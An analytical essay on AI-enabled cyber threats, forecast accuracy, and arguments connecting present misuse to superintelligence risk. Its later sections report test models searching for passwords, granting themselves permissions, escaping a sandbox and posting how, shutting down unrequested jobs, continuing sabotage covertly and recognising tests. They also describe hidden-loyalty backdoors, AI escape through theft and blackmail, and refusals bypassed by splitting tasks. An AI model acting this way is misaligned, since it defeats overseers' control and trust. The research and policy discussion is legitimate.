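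Developers can also change their own rules. An early version of OpenAI's framework treated a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out key hacking tasks. OpenAI later dropped this measure, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* found no published reason for the change. Anthropic had named hacking as a possible serious risk but had not set a threshold, and it then left the category out of its February 2026 policy. Anthropic therefore had no formal threshold for hacking, even though its models appear in most of the published hacking cases. It still tested its models for hacking ability and did not release Mythos Preview to the public.

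SaferAI's criticism applies even to an honest and consistent developer. A capability threshold triggers safeguards without measuring risk, so the developer can't tell how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they are enough. In the invented example above, a developer using a threshold might correctly detect that AI had raised the attackers' success rate to 7.5%, but would not learn from it that losses had still doubled after defenders brought the rate back to 5%.

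Developers are well placed to assess a model because they see it before anyone else and can test it without its safeguards. OpenAI also gave its own products its highest risk rating, which a company that cared only about sales would have avoided. But the public has more reason to trust that rating because a government institute also tested the models. Anterola and colleagues want common minimum thresholds that outside auditors can check, with companies free to be stricter.

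### How earlier forecasts turned out

Officials and researchers have also used threat models to predict what attackers would do, and some of those predictions are now old enough to check against what happened.

| Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 2018: careful, tailored attacks will become possible on a large scale | Correct, but mostly after the five-year horizon |
| 2018: attackers will exploit flaws in other people's AI systems | Correct |
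| January 2024: to 2025, AI will mainly improve existing methods | Correct |
| January 2024: AI will increase the number and impact of attacks | Probably correct, but nobody has isolated AI's share |
| January 2024: only actors with expertise, money and good training data will benefit in sophisticated attacks to 2025 | Mostly wrong |
| May 2025: AI will shorten the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation | Probably correct |
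| May 2025: fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely to 2027 | Still open, but looking doubtful |

The 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of change. Cheap tailored phishing and cloned voices both arrived, and one criminal in Anthropic's 2026 report stole secrets by feeding hidden instructions to another company's AI system. The 2018 report's timing was too early, since its five-year horizon ended in early 2023 and nearly all the documented hacking cases are from 2025 or later. It gave no probabilities, and its warnings applied only if defences were weak, so it is hard to say what would have proved them wrong.

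Britain's NCSC has made forecasts that are easier to check because its assessments use a fixed probability scale. "Unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25 to 35%, "highly likely" means 80 to 90%, and "almost certain" means at least 95%.

In January 2024 the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* predicted that AI would help most with phishing and other deception, and very little with moving around inside a victim's network. Only 6.5% of the accounts Anthropic banned up to March 2026 had used AI for such movement, which fits the prediction. The agency wrongly expected that attackers would need high-quality data to train AI for advanced uses. The extortionist and the Chinese spies of 2025 both used an ordinary commercial coding agent.

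The NCSC made a similar mistake in May 2025. Its *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* linked AI's help with zero-days to skilled attackers who could adapt models or build their own, but a year later a lone activist used Claude to find an undocumented flaw in WordPress. The assessment did correctly identify the search for flaws as the most significant development to come, when most published cases involved phishing and simple malware.

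The NCSC assessment's best-known judgement was that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely to 2027, and that skilled people would have to stay involved. The exploit_agent system that Google found in November 2026 comes close to contradicting this, but it automated only the work from finding a flaw to gaining access. GPT-6.2 Astra took over a whole network unaided, but only in a test. The forecast may hold if "to 2027" means the start of that year, but looks much less likely to hold if it means the end. Even if it fails, one failure would not show that the NCSC had judged the odds badly, because an event with a 30% chance should still happen about three times in ten.

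Experts overestimated AI in the laboratory trial with novices described earlier, but forecasters underestimated it in hacking. This may be because better software was enough to remove the bottleneck in hacking, whereas people in the laboratory still had to work with their hands.

### Official warnings for 2026 to 2028

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). It predicted that the leading models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and added, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The statement gives no probabilities and names no specific event, so nobody can score it as strictly as the NCSC's assessments. But less than six months later two models beat the UK's hardest cyber range, which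 roughly fits the prediction.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, was more cautious. Its experts agreed that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in attacks, but left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

The NCSC extended its forecasts to 2028 that November, in its annual review and a separate assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. Constantin reports that the agency considers it highly likely that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. The agency also considers it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in hacking to pursue their geopolitical goals.

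Both forecasts could come true fairly easily. Suspected Russian and Chinese state groups were already using AI for espionage in 2025 and 2026. Criminals are likely to attack infrastructure with ransomware whether or not they have AI, and most of the hackers Anthropic banned had used AI to write malware. If "AI-powered" includes malware that AI helped to write, such an attack may already have happened without anyone being able to prove it. The forecast would be more informative if it specified malware that makes its own decisions during an attack.

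A prediction by Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, is more useful to defenders. In June he said that by 2028 attackers would likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, as RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports. This points to a bottleneck for attackers, the labour of finding and attacking thousands of neglected systems, and to a defence, which is to replace or isolate those systems. It also fits the NCSC's records, in which 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began in one of four familiar ways, such as phishing or the misuse of valid accounts.

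AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that on 3 November the NCSC still expected AI to improve existing methods more than uncover new flaws. KBY Technologies reports that on 1 December, after the Zero Energy result, the agency described "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reassess their risk. A company that had based its security budget on the forecast to 2028 had reason to reconsider that budget four weeks later.

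## Arguments from present misuse to superintelligence risk

Superintelligence does not exist yet, so nobody can estimate its harms the way researchers can roughly estimate next year's losses from ransomware. People who link it to present misuse have to rely on argument, and they draw quite different conclusions from much the same cases. Some expect criminals and terrorists to do far more damage with better systems, while others fear that a misaligned system will adopt criminals' methods. People also argue that many smaller harms will leave society too weak to cope, that a small group will use AI to seize power, and that today's harms are a useful warning.

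### The same people with better tools

The simplest argument is that people who misuse AI now will do more harm as it improves. It has four premises:

1. Some people want to cause serious harm, and some always will.
2. More capable AI lets such people cause more harm.
3. They will be able to get it.
4. Defences will not improve enough to cancel out the effect.

There is good evidence that better AI lets people do more harm by hacking, and that they can get access to it. In RAND's tests, coding agents completed attacks that hardly any novice had managed with a chatbot, and open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. The premise about motives is harder to support, because most of the people in the case reports wanted money, secrets or political advantage. A thief with a superintelligence would probably steal more, but would still need a working economy to spend the money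 in. The argument for a global catastrophe therefore depends on people with other motives, or on a thief who causes one by accident.

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) discusses the few people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom, a philosopher, calls them the "apocalyptic residual". In his thought experiment, anyone can build a nuclear bomb from common materials, whereas real bombs take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Governments couldn't keep the method secret for long, because other scientists would rediscover it, and they couldn't get rid of materials found in every household. Bostrom expects that in that world, nihilists, extortionists and people who wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities.

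Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck.

Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from acting illegally, countries have no reliable way to solve shared problems, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output lasting over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether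 the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Suppose one person in ten million would use such a weapon. If only 1,000 experts could make it, the chance that any of them would use it would be about 1 in 10,000. If 100 million people could make it, about ten of them would use it. The danger therefore depends more on how many people can make the weapon than on how criminals usually behave.

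In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang apply similar reasoning to AI. Their example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 in a chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. They think AI could help a similar group do far worse. They also argue that attackers have the advantage in biology and infrastructure. A new disease can spread faster than scientists can develop a treatment, and power and water systems often run old software that nobody can update without stopping the service. Their claim about biology is still mostly a forecast, since AI in mid-2025 probably helped novices only modestly in the laboratory.

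In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise about defences. They argue that a model often can't recognise misuse, because a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the user wants it for marketing or phishing. They would therefore place the main defences at later stages of an attack, in spam filters, browsers, staff training and checks on orders for biological materials. Those defences work whether or not the attacker used AI, and defenders can use AI to improve them.

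The Knight First Amendment Institute's later essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds a historical example. Programs that search for software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them too, and had an advantage because they had better access to their own systems. Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, likewise doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom describes, and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

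Defenders mostly learned from attacks they survived, which weakens this objection. Internet worms caused billions of dollars in damage before browsers, operating systems and update practices improved. A defence against an attack on the scale Bostrom has in mind would have to work the first time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI could again upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. They also concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for the slow organisational changes that delay AI's effects on the economy.

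*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, adds that gradual early effects do not show that AI will keep resembling earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, so their objection does not cover state weapons programmes.

The argument is therefore strong for theft and for attacks on neglected computer systems. Whether it extends to catastrophe depends on whether AI will make some weapon both extremely destructive and easy to get. Cases of fraud and data theft, however many there are, can't show whether it will.

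### A misaligned system using criminals' methods

In the second argument, the danger comes from the AI system itself. Criminal misuse is relevant because criminals have already tried methods the system might use.

1. Whatever aims a misaligned system pursued, money, computers and human helpers would be useful to it.
2. Hacking, fraud and persuasion can supply all of these.
3. A superintelligence would be better at them than any criminal.
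4. It would choose to use them.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) explains the two ideas behind the claim that almost any aim would lead a system to seek resources. The orthogonality thesis is that a system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system need not have good goals. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals tend to produce similar intermediate goals. A system built to make paperclips and a system built to prove a theorem would both achieve more with extra computers, and neither could finish if somebody switched it off. Either might therefore resist people without malice towards them.

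Hendrycks and colleagues use North Korea, which has taken billions through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, to illustrate what an AI system that had escaped control could do. The system could steal in the same way, pay to run copies of itself in scattered data centres, and use private messages or camera footage to blackmail people who opposed it.

The case reports mainly support the claim that criminal methods can supply what a misaligned system would need. They include many thefts of money and computer access, and in one trial people trusted an AI agent more than a human after a week of chatting. But criminals still needed people to launder money, receive company laptops or appear on live video calls. A misaligned system would have to recruit people for such jobs. Those recruits might not need to know who they were working for, and the local staff of the Russian front organisation in Latin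 America apparently didn't know.

Evidence that a method works is not evidence that a system would choose it. Burglars have shown that many houses are easy to break into, but a homeowner can't infer from this that the cleaner will steal. The distinction is clearer as a formula:

*chance of a takeover by this route = chance that the system tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries*

If someone thought there was a 1% chance that the system would try, and misuse evidence persuaded them to raise its chance of success if it tried from 10% to 50%, their estimate of the overall risk would rise from 0.1% to 0.5%. If they thought the system would never try, their estimate would stay at zero.

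Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a dangerous system would get control of anything important, because people would notice its faults first. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power, but they regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI systems to detect deception, and rely on further defences outside the model.

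Any reply has to come from tests of model behaviour, because misuse cases provide no evidence about what a model would do if nobody asked it to cause harm. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) collect such evidence in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, using documents about Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic restricted to selected defenders. Early versions searched for passwords and gave themselves permissions they were not supposed to have. One escaped from a restricted environment and then posted details of how it had escaped on public websites. Another, told to end a single job, shut down others as well.

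Nearly all the severe incidents involved early versions, and Anthropic describes the final model as greatly improved. However, Anthropic's risk report states that Mythos Preview can still sometimes take concerning actions to get around obstacles to a task. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model did not start sabotage on its own in its tests. When testers placed it partway through an act of sabotage, it continued twice as often as its predecessors, covertly in most of those cases.

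These findings partly answer the objection by showing that a system can choose to break in or steal when its user wanted neither. But in most of these incidents the model was trying to finish a task that somebody had given it, and there is little evidence that it was gathering resources for long-term aims of its own. A system that steals a password to finish a short job has no use for it afterwards, but a system given the job of running a company for a year would benefit from many more passwords and much more money.

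### Whether misuse and misalignment are continuous

People disagree about whether misuse and misalignment are separate problems or two ends of the same problem. Verma and Tkeshelashvili, of the Institute for Security and Technology, argue that policymakers should not view Mythos Preview only as a tool that hackers might misuse. They also want to know what a highly capable model does when given a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfectly enforced limits. They are particularly worried that unauthorised users could get hold of such a model and cause a loss of control, intentionally or not.

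Hendrycks and colleagues describe how somemight deliberately release an AI that no one can control. A user instructed ChaosGPT, an early AI agent, to cause harm, and it achieved nothing. A far more capable agent instructed to survive and spread might escape anyone's control, which would be both misuse and loss of control.

Such events range continuously from those in which a person specifies every step to those in which a system acts on aims that nobody gave it. Most of the recent hacking cases fall in between. As people delegate more to AI systems, their intentions explain less of what happens.

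Misuse and misalignment need largely different remedies, and progress on alignment can make misuse easier. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some other defences help against both.

| Defence | Against a person misusing a model | Against a misaligned system |
|---|---|---|
| Banning the user's account | Works until the person gets another account | Little help, because the user may have done nothing wrong |
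| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Works until the person disguises the request | Little help if nobody requested the harm |
| Installing software updates quickly | Closes a way into the victim's network | Closes the same way in |
| Checking orders for dangerous biological materials | Makes a weapon harder to build | Also makes a weapon harder to build |
| Protecting a model's files | Keeps thieves from running it unsupervised | Makes it harder for the system to copy itself elsewhere |

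Greater capability can increase both dangers. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far but also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk, though it judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients on more dangerous climbs. If a new model misbehaves half as often but does three times as much damage each time, the expected damage rises by half. Verma and Tkeshelashvili object to the comparison because climbers choose to take the risk, whereas the public is more like passengers on a plane. This is a good reason not to treat the risk as voluntary, but it doesn't change the expected damage.

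Narayanan and Kapoor think the two dangers differ in a more basic way. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until better measurements resolved the question. The chance of a nuclear war is different, because more observation is unlikely to settle whether one will happen.

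If they are right, researchers should be able to learn a lot about misalignment by studying models directly. This is harder when a model can recognise a test. Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, so its good behaviour in those tests is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Criminal use of models in the real world doesn't solve this problem, because a model that obeys a criminal may or may not have a hidden aim.

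### Harms that accumulate

Many people picture an AI catastrophe as a single overwhelming event. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which a series of smaller harms weakens society until some shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. By then, AI has filled the news with convincing fakes, made household devices easy to hack, spread surveillance, and put huge numbers of people out of work. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. A healthier society might have recovered from the blackout, but in this one, already unstable financial markets collapse, people who no longer trust any news source turn on one another, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

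This scenario does not require a superintelligence. Connecting it to superintelligence risk requires arguing that misuse damages institutions such as regulators, the press and international negotiations, that the damage builds up faster than people repair it, and that the weakened institutions would then fail to manage superintelligence where healthy ones would have succeeded. The last step is necessary because if healthy institutions would also fail, the earlier damage makes no difference to the outcome.

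*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) comes closer to this argument. An existential risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or reduces people's ability to respond to one, without being one itself. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it might push countries to develop or use more dangerous weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen diagram how existing AI could contribute to nuclear war, pandemics, environmental disaster, lasting dictatorship and the creation of misaligned AI.

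Tension between states seems to matter most in the diagram by Hendrycks and colleagues. It could start an arms race in which developers neglect safety to finish first. They fear that officials might then accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. By comparison, when some scientists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million.

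Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not consider AI's effects on cybersecurity a primary risk factor. They think these effects matter only through relations between states. If so, most of the thefts in the case reports give this argument little support, however large they were. The suspected Russian and Chinese espionage campaigns could give it more, because they could contribute to an arms race.

The main weakness is that the chain of causes is long and nobody has measured most of it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call comparisons based on their diagram "speculative at best". To use invented numbers, if a catastrophe requires six steps and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has only about a 12% chance of happening. But several chains may lead to catastrophe. If there are three, independent and equally likely, the chance that at least one reaches the end is about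 31%. A long chain is therefore not a reason to dismiss the argument, but there is little data for estimating the real probabilities.

Kasirzadeh replies to a similar objection by arguing that a complex model is more realistic than the story of the paperclip maximiser. As a remedy, Kasirzadeh proposes monitoring how harms combine, looking for early signs of instability, and simulating the process on computers. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the accumulative hypothesis is too complicated to be true, but it doesn't yet explain how to test the hypothesis, because a model with enough interacting parts can probably produce either a collapse or a recovery.

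Even the early steps are doubtful in some areas. Most of the propaganda operations described earlier reached few people, and none of the reports measured a loss of trust. Researchers could begin by testing a small part of the chain, such as whether trust in a hospital or election office falls after an AI-assisted attack and how long it takes to recover.

Earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, which also offers some reassurance. Kasirzadeh responds that the modern world is much more closely connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That is true, but connections also help countries send one another medicines, equipment and advice.

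Not all gradual damage comes from misuse. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, lawful automation causes much of the economic harm. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how companies and armed forces could come to depend on AI too heavily to switch it off, without anyone intending to surrender control. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry more about gradual harms than sudden ones, but they mainly blame people and companies pursuing their own interests, and they think such harms are unlikely to be existential. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that they should have made it clearer that resilience also matters for these more diffuse risks. Someone who accepts the accumulative hypothesis could therefore still think that criminals play a minor part in the damage.

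### Seizing power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar are concerned with people who are already powerful. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People who seize or keep power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate, and those others can refuse.
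2. Advanced AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and advisers.
3. Some leaders would use it to take power if they could.
4. Courts, rivals and the public would not be able to stop them.

"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him or her. Someone at an AI company could give its systems a loyalty that stays hidden until the army or government depends on them. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI with superhuman abilities in hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion, and use it to increase their power until nobody could resist them.

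The obvious objection is that present misuse looks nothing like a coup, and that many small effects would not add up to one. A lone activist who breaks into 14 organisations is far from controlling an army, and the influence operations in the case reports reached few people.

But two of the state cases, the surveillance system in Mali and the Chinese office that compiled files on religious figures, support the premise that rulers will need fewer people to carry out tasks that some of those people might refuse. Neither case was an attempt to seize power, since both governments already had it.

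A model can also refuse, as a soldier can, and Claude often did. Operators frequently got around its refusals by splitting a task into harmless-looking parts, which would be much harder with soldiers who talk to one another. A government or company that trains its own model could remove the refusals.

The case reports are also unlikely to include the people Davidson and colleagues have in mind. AI companies report on their customers, so their own executives, and governments that run models on their own computers, would not appear even if they were misusing AI. The absence of powerful offenders from these reports is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

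The strength of the argument probably depends on how soon AI can replace people who use force, since a ruler with detailed files on the population can still lose power without soldiers. The Russian team's software for drones that choose their own targets is a small step in that direction, but it was not yet a usable weapon.

A seizure of power could also lead to loss of control. One commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems, because most people would oppose the plot and so could not help supervise the systems. If the systems were misaligned, they could then very easily take power for themselves.

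Measures against other forms of misuse can make this danger worse, because restricting a model to keep it from criminals also gives exclusive access to those still allowed to use it. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced chips and protect models from theft, so that terrorists can't get AI capable of helping them make weapons. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that tight control of the strongest models could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies.

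Hendrycks and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They oppose a single national project to build superintelligence, because a country that alone possessed one could dominate all others. They expect rivals to threaten to sabotage any such project, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The threat of sabotage might deter one state from dominating another, but it would do little to protect citizens whose own government used AI against them.

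### Misuse as a warning

The most hopeful argument is that present misuse gives people time to prepare. This works only if the harms are visible, governments and companies respond to them, and the response helps against superintelligence as well as today's criminals.

Visible events do not always produce agreement about AI risk. Lusthaus (2026) describes the reaction to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview. The BBC reported that finance ministers and central bankers were seriously concerned about the model, while sceptical experts called the news a "nothingburger". If nothing terrible follows such an announcement, the sceptics may seem right even if restrictions on the model prevented the harm.

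Responses can also be slow. Kapoor and Narayanan advocate resilience but describe the US government's efforts to improve it as "underwhelming". When they wrote, the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as transparency requirements and protection for safety researchers. They suggest that restrictions on AI companies appeal to officials partly because the executive branch can impose them alone, whereas resilience requires many agencies and organisations to work together.

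A warning can also lead people to act on the wrong problem. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime. The US government also tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it, and later gave up. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

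The Stimson Center sees a similar danger in the reaction to Mythos Preview, because a focus on keeping models from bad actors may take money and attention away from repairing vulnerable systems. For superintelligence, the equivalent mistake would be to keep improving filters against malicious users while doing little about AI systems that might cause harm even when no one misuses them.

Surviving attacks that use current AI can make people complacent about superintelligence, even though experience with data theft provides almost no practice in stopping a system that far exceeds every human expert. Bostrom points out that in some of his scenarios, the necessary protections would have to exist before the dangerous technology did. In those scenarios, a society that waited for a clear warning would act too late.

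The best reply is to choose measures that would be worthwhile whatever happens. Narayanan and Kapoor list early warning systems, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government. They hope that people who disagree about superintelligence can agree on these. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss one another's work, notes that their case against premature regulation does not cover laws on present AI harms, such as deepfakes.

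They admit that this agreement has limits. They also want governments to promote competition and open models, which would make the strongest AI widely available to defenders but, they acknowledge, might make a superintelligence harder to control. Two governments could take the same wave of cybercrime equally seriously and respond in opposite ways, one by releasing more models and the other by restricting access to them. Whether either had prepared for superintelligence would depend on what superintelligence turned out to be like, and the cybercrime would provide little evidence about that.

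### If superintelligence is lethal whoever builds it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think most of these distinctions stop mattering once a superintelligence exists. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whatever its makers intended. Developers train a model until it performs well rather than designing its aims piece by piece, and they cannot tell what it will pursue when it is far more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares think almost any aims a superintelligence ended up with would be easier to achieve without people in the way. They also think humanity would lose the conflict and could not learn from the failure and try again. They want an international ban on building such systems.

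If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, nobody can misuse a superintelligence for long. A dictator or a gang that built one would die along with everyone else, so evidence about what such people want from AI is of little use for predicting the outcome. Present models usually obey the criminals who use them, but this is not reassuring on their view, because they do not predict that weak systems will rebel, and they expect good behaviour in a weak system to be a poor guide to the behaviour of a much stronger one.

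Misuse evidence could still help to estimate how many groups a ban would have to stop. Stolen keys, attempts to reach unreleased models and large-scale copying of models' answers are evidence of how quickly abilities spread beyond the companies that first develop them. If a capable open-weight model follows the best closed one within months, a ban that covered only the leading companies would soon fail. Banned users have returned within days or switched to another company's model, which suggests that a ban enforced in only one country would have similar gaps.

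Evidence of misuse might also help people judge whether a ban on building superintelligence is achievable. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons was at least somewhat enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, and that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. Hendrycks and colleagues think advanced chips could be a similar bottleneck. Criminals can steal access to an existing model, but training a superintelligence would probably require a great many chips in places that other governments could find. So the ease with which criminals obtain today's models may make a ban look harder to enforce than it would be.

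Hendrycks and colleagues agree with part of the bleak forecast, since they think people would very probably lose control if they let AI systems conduct AI research at full speed without human involvement. But they compare controlling that process to steering a large institution, which requires constant correction, and they don't rule out that people could do it well. If people can, it matters who builds a superintelligence and what they want it for. Someone who gave Yudkowsky and Soares an even chance of being right would therefore still have reason to worry about thieves and dictators.
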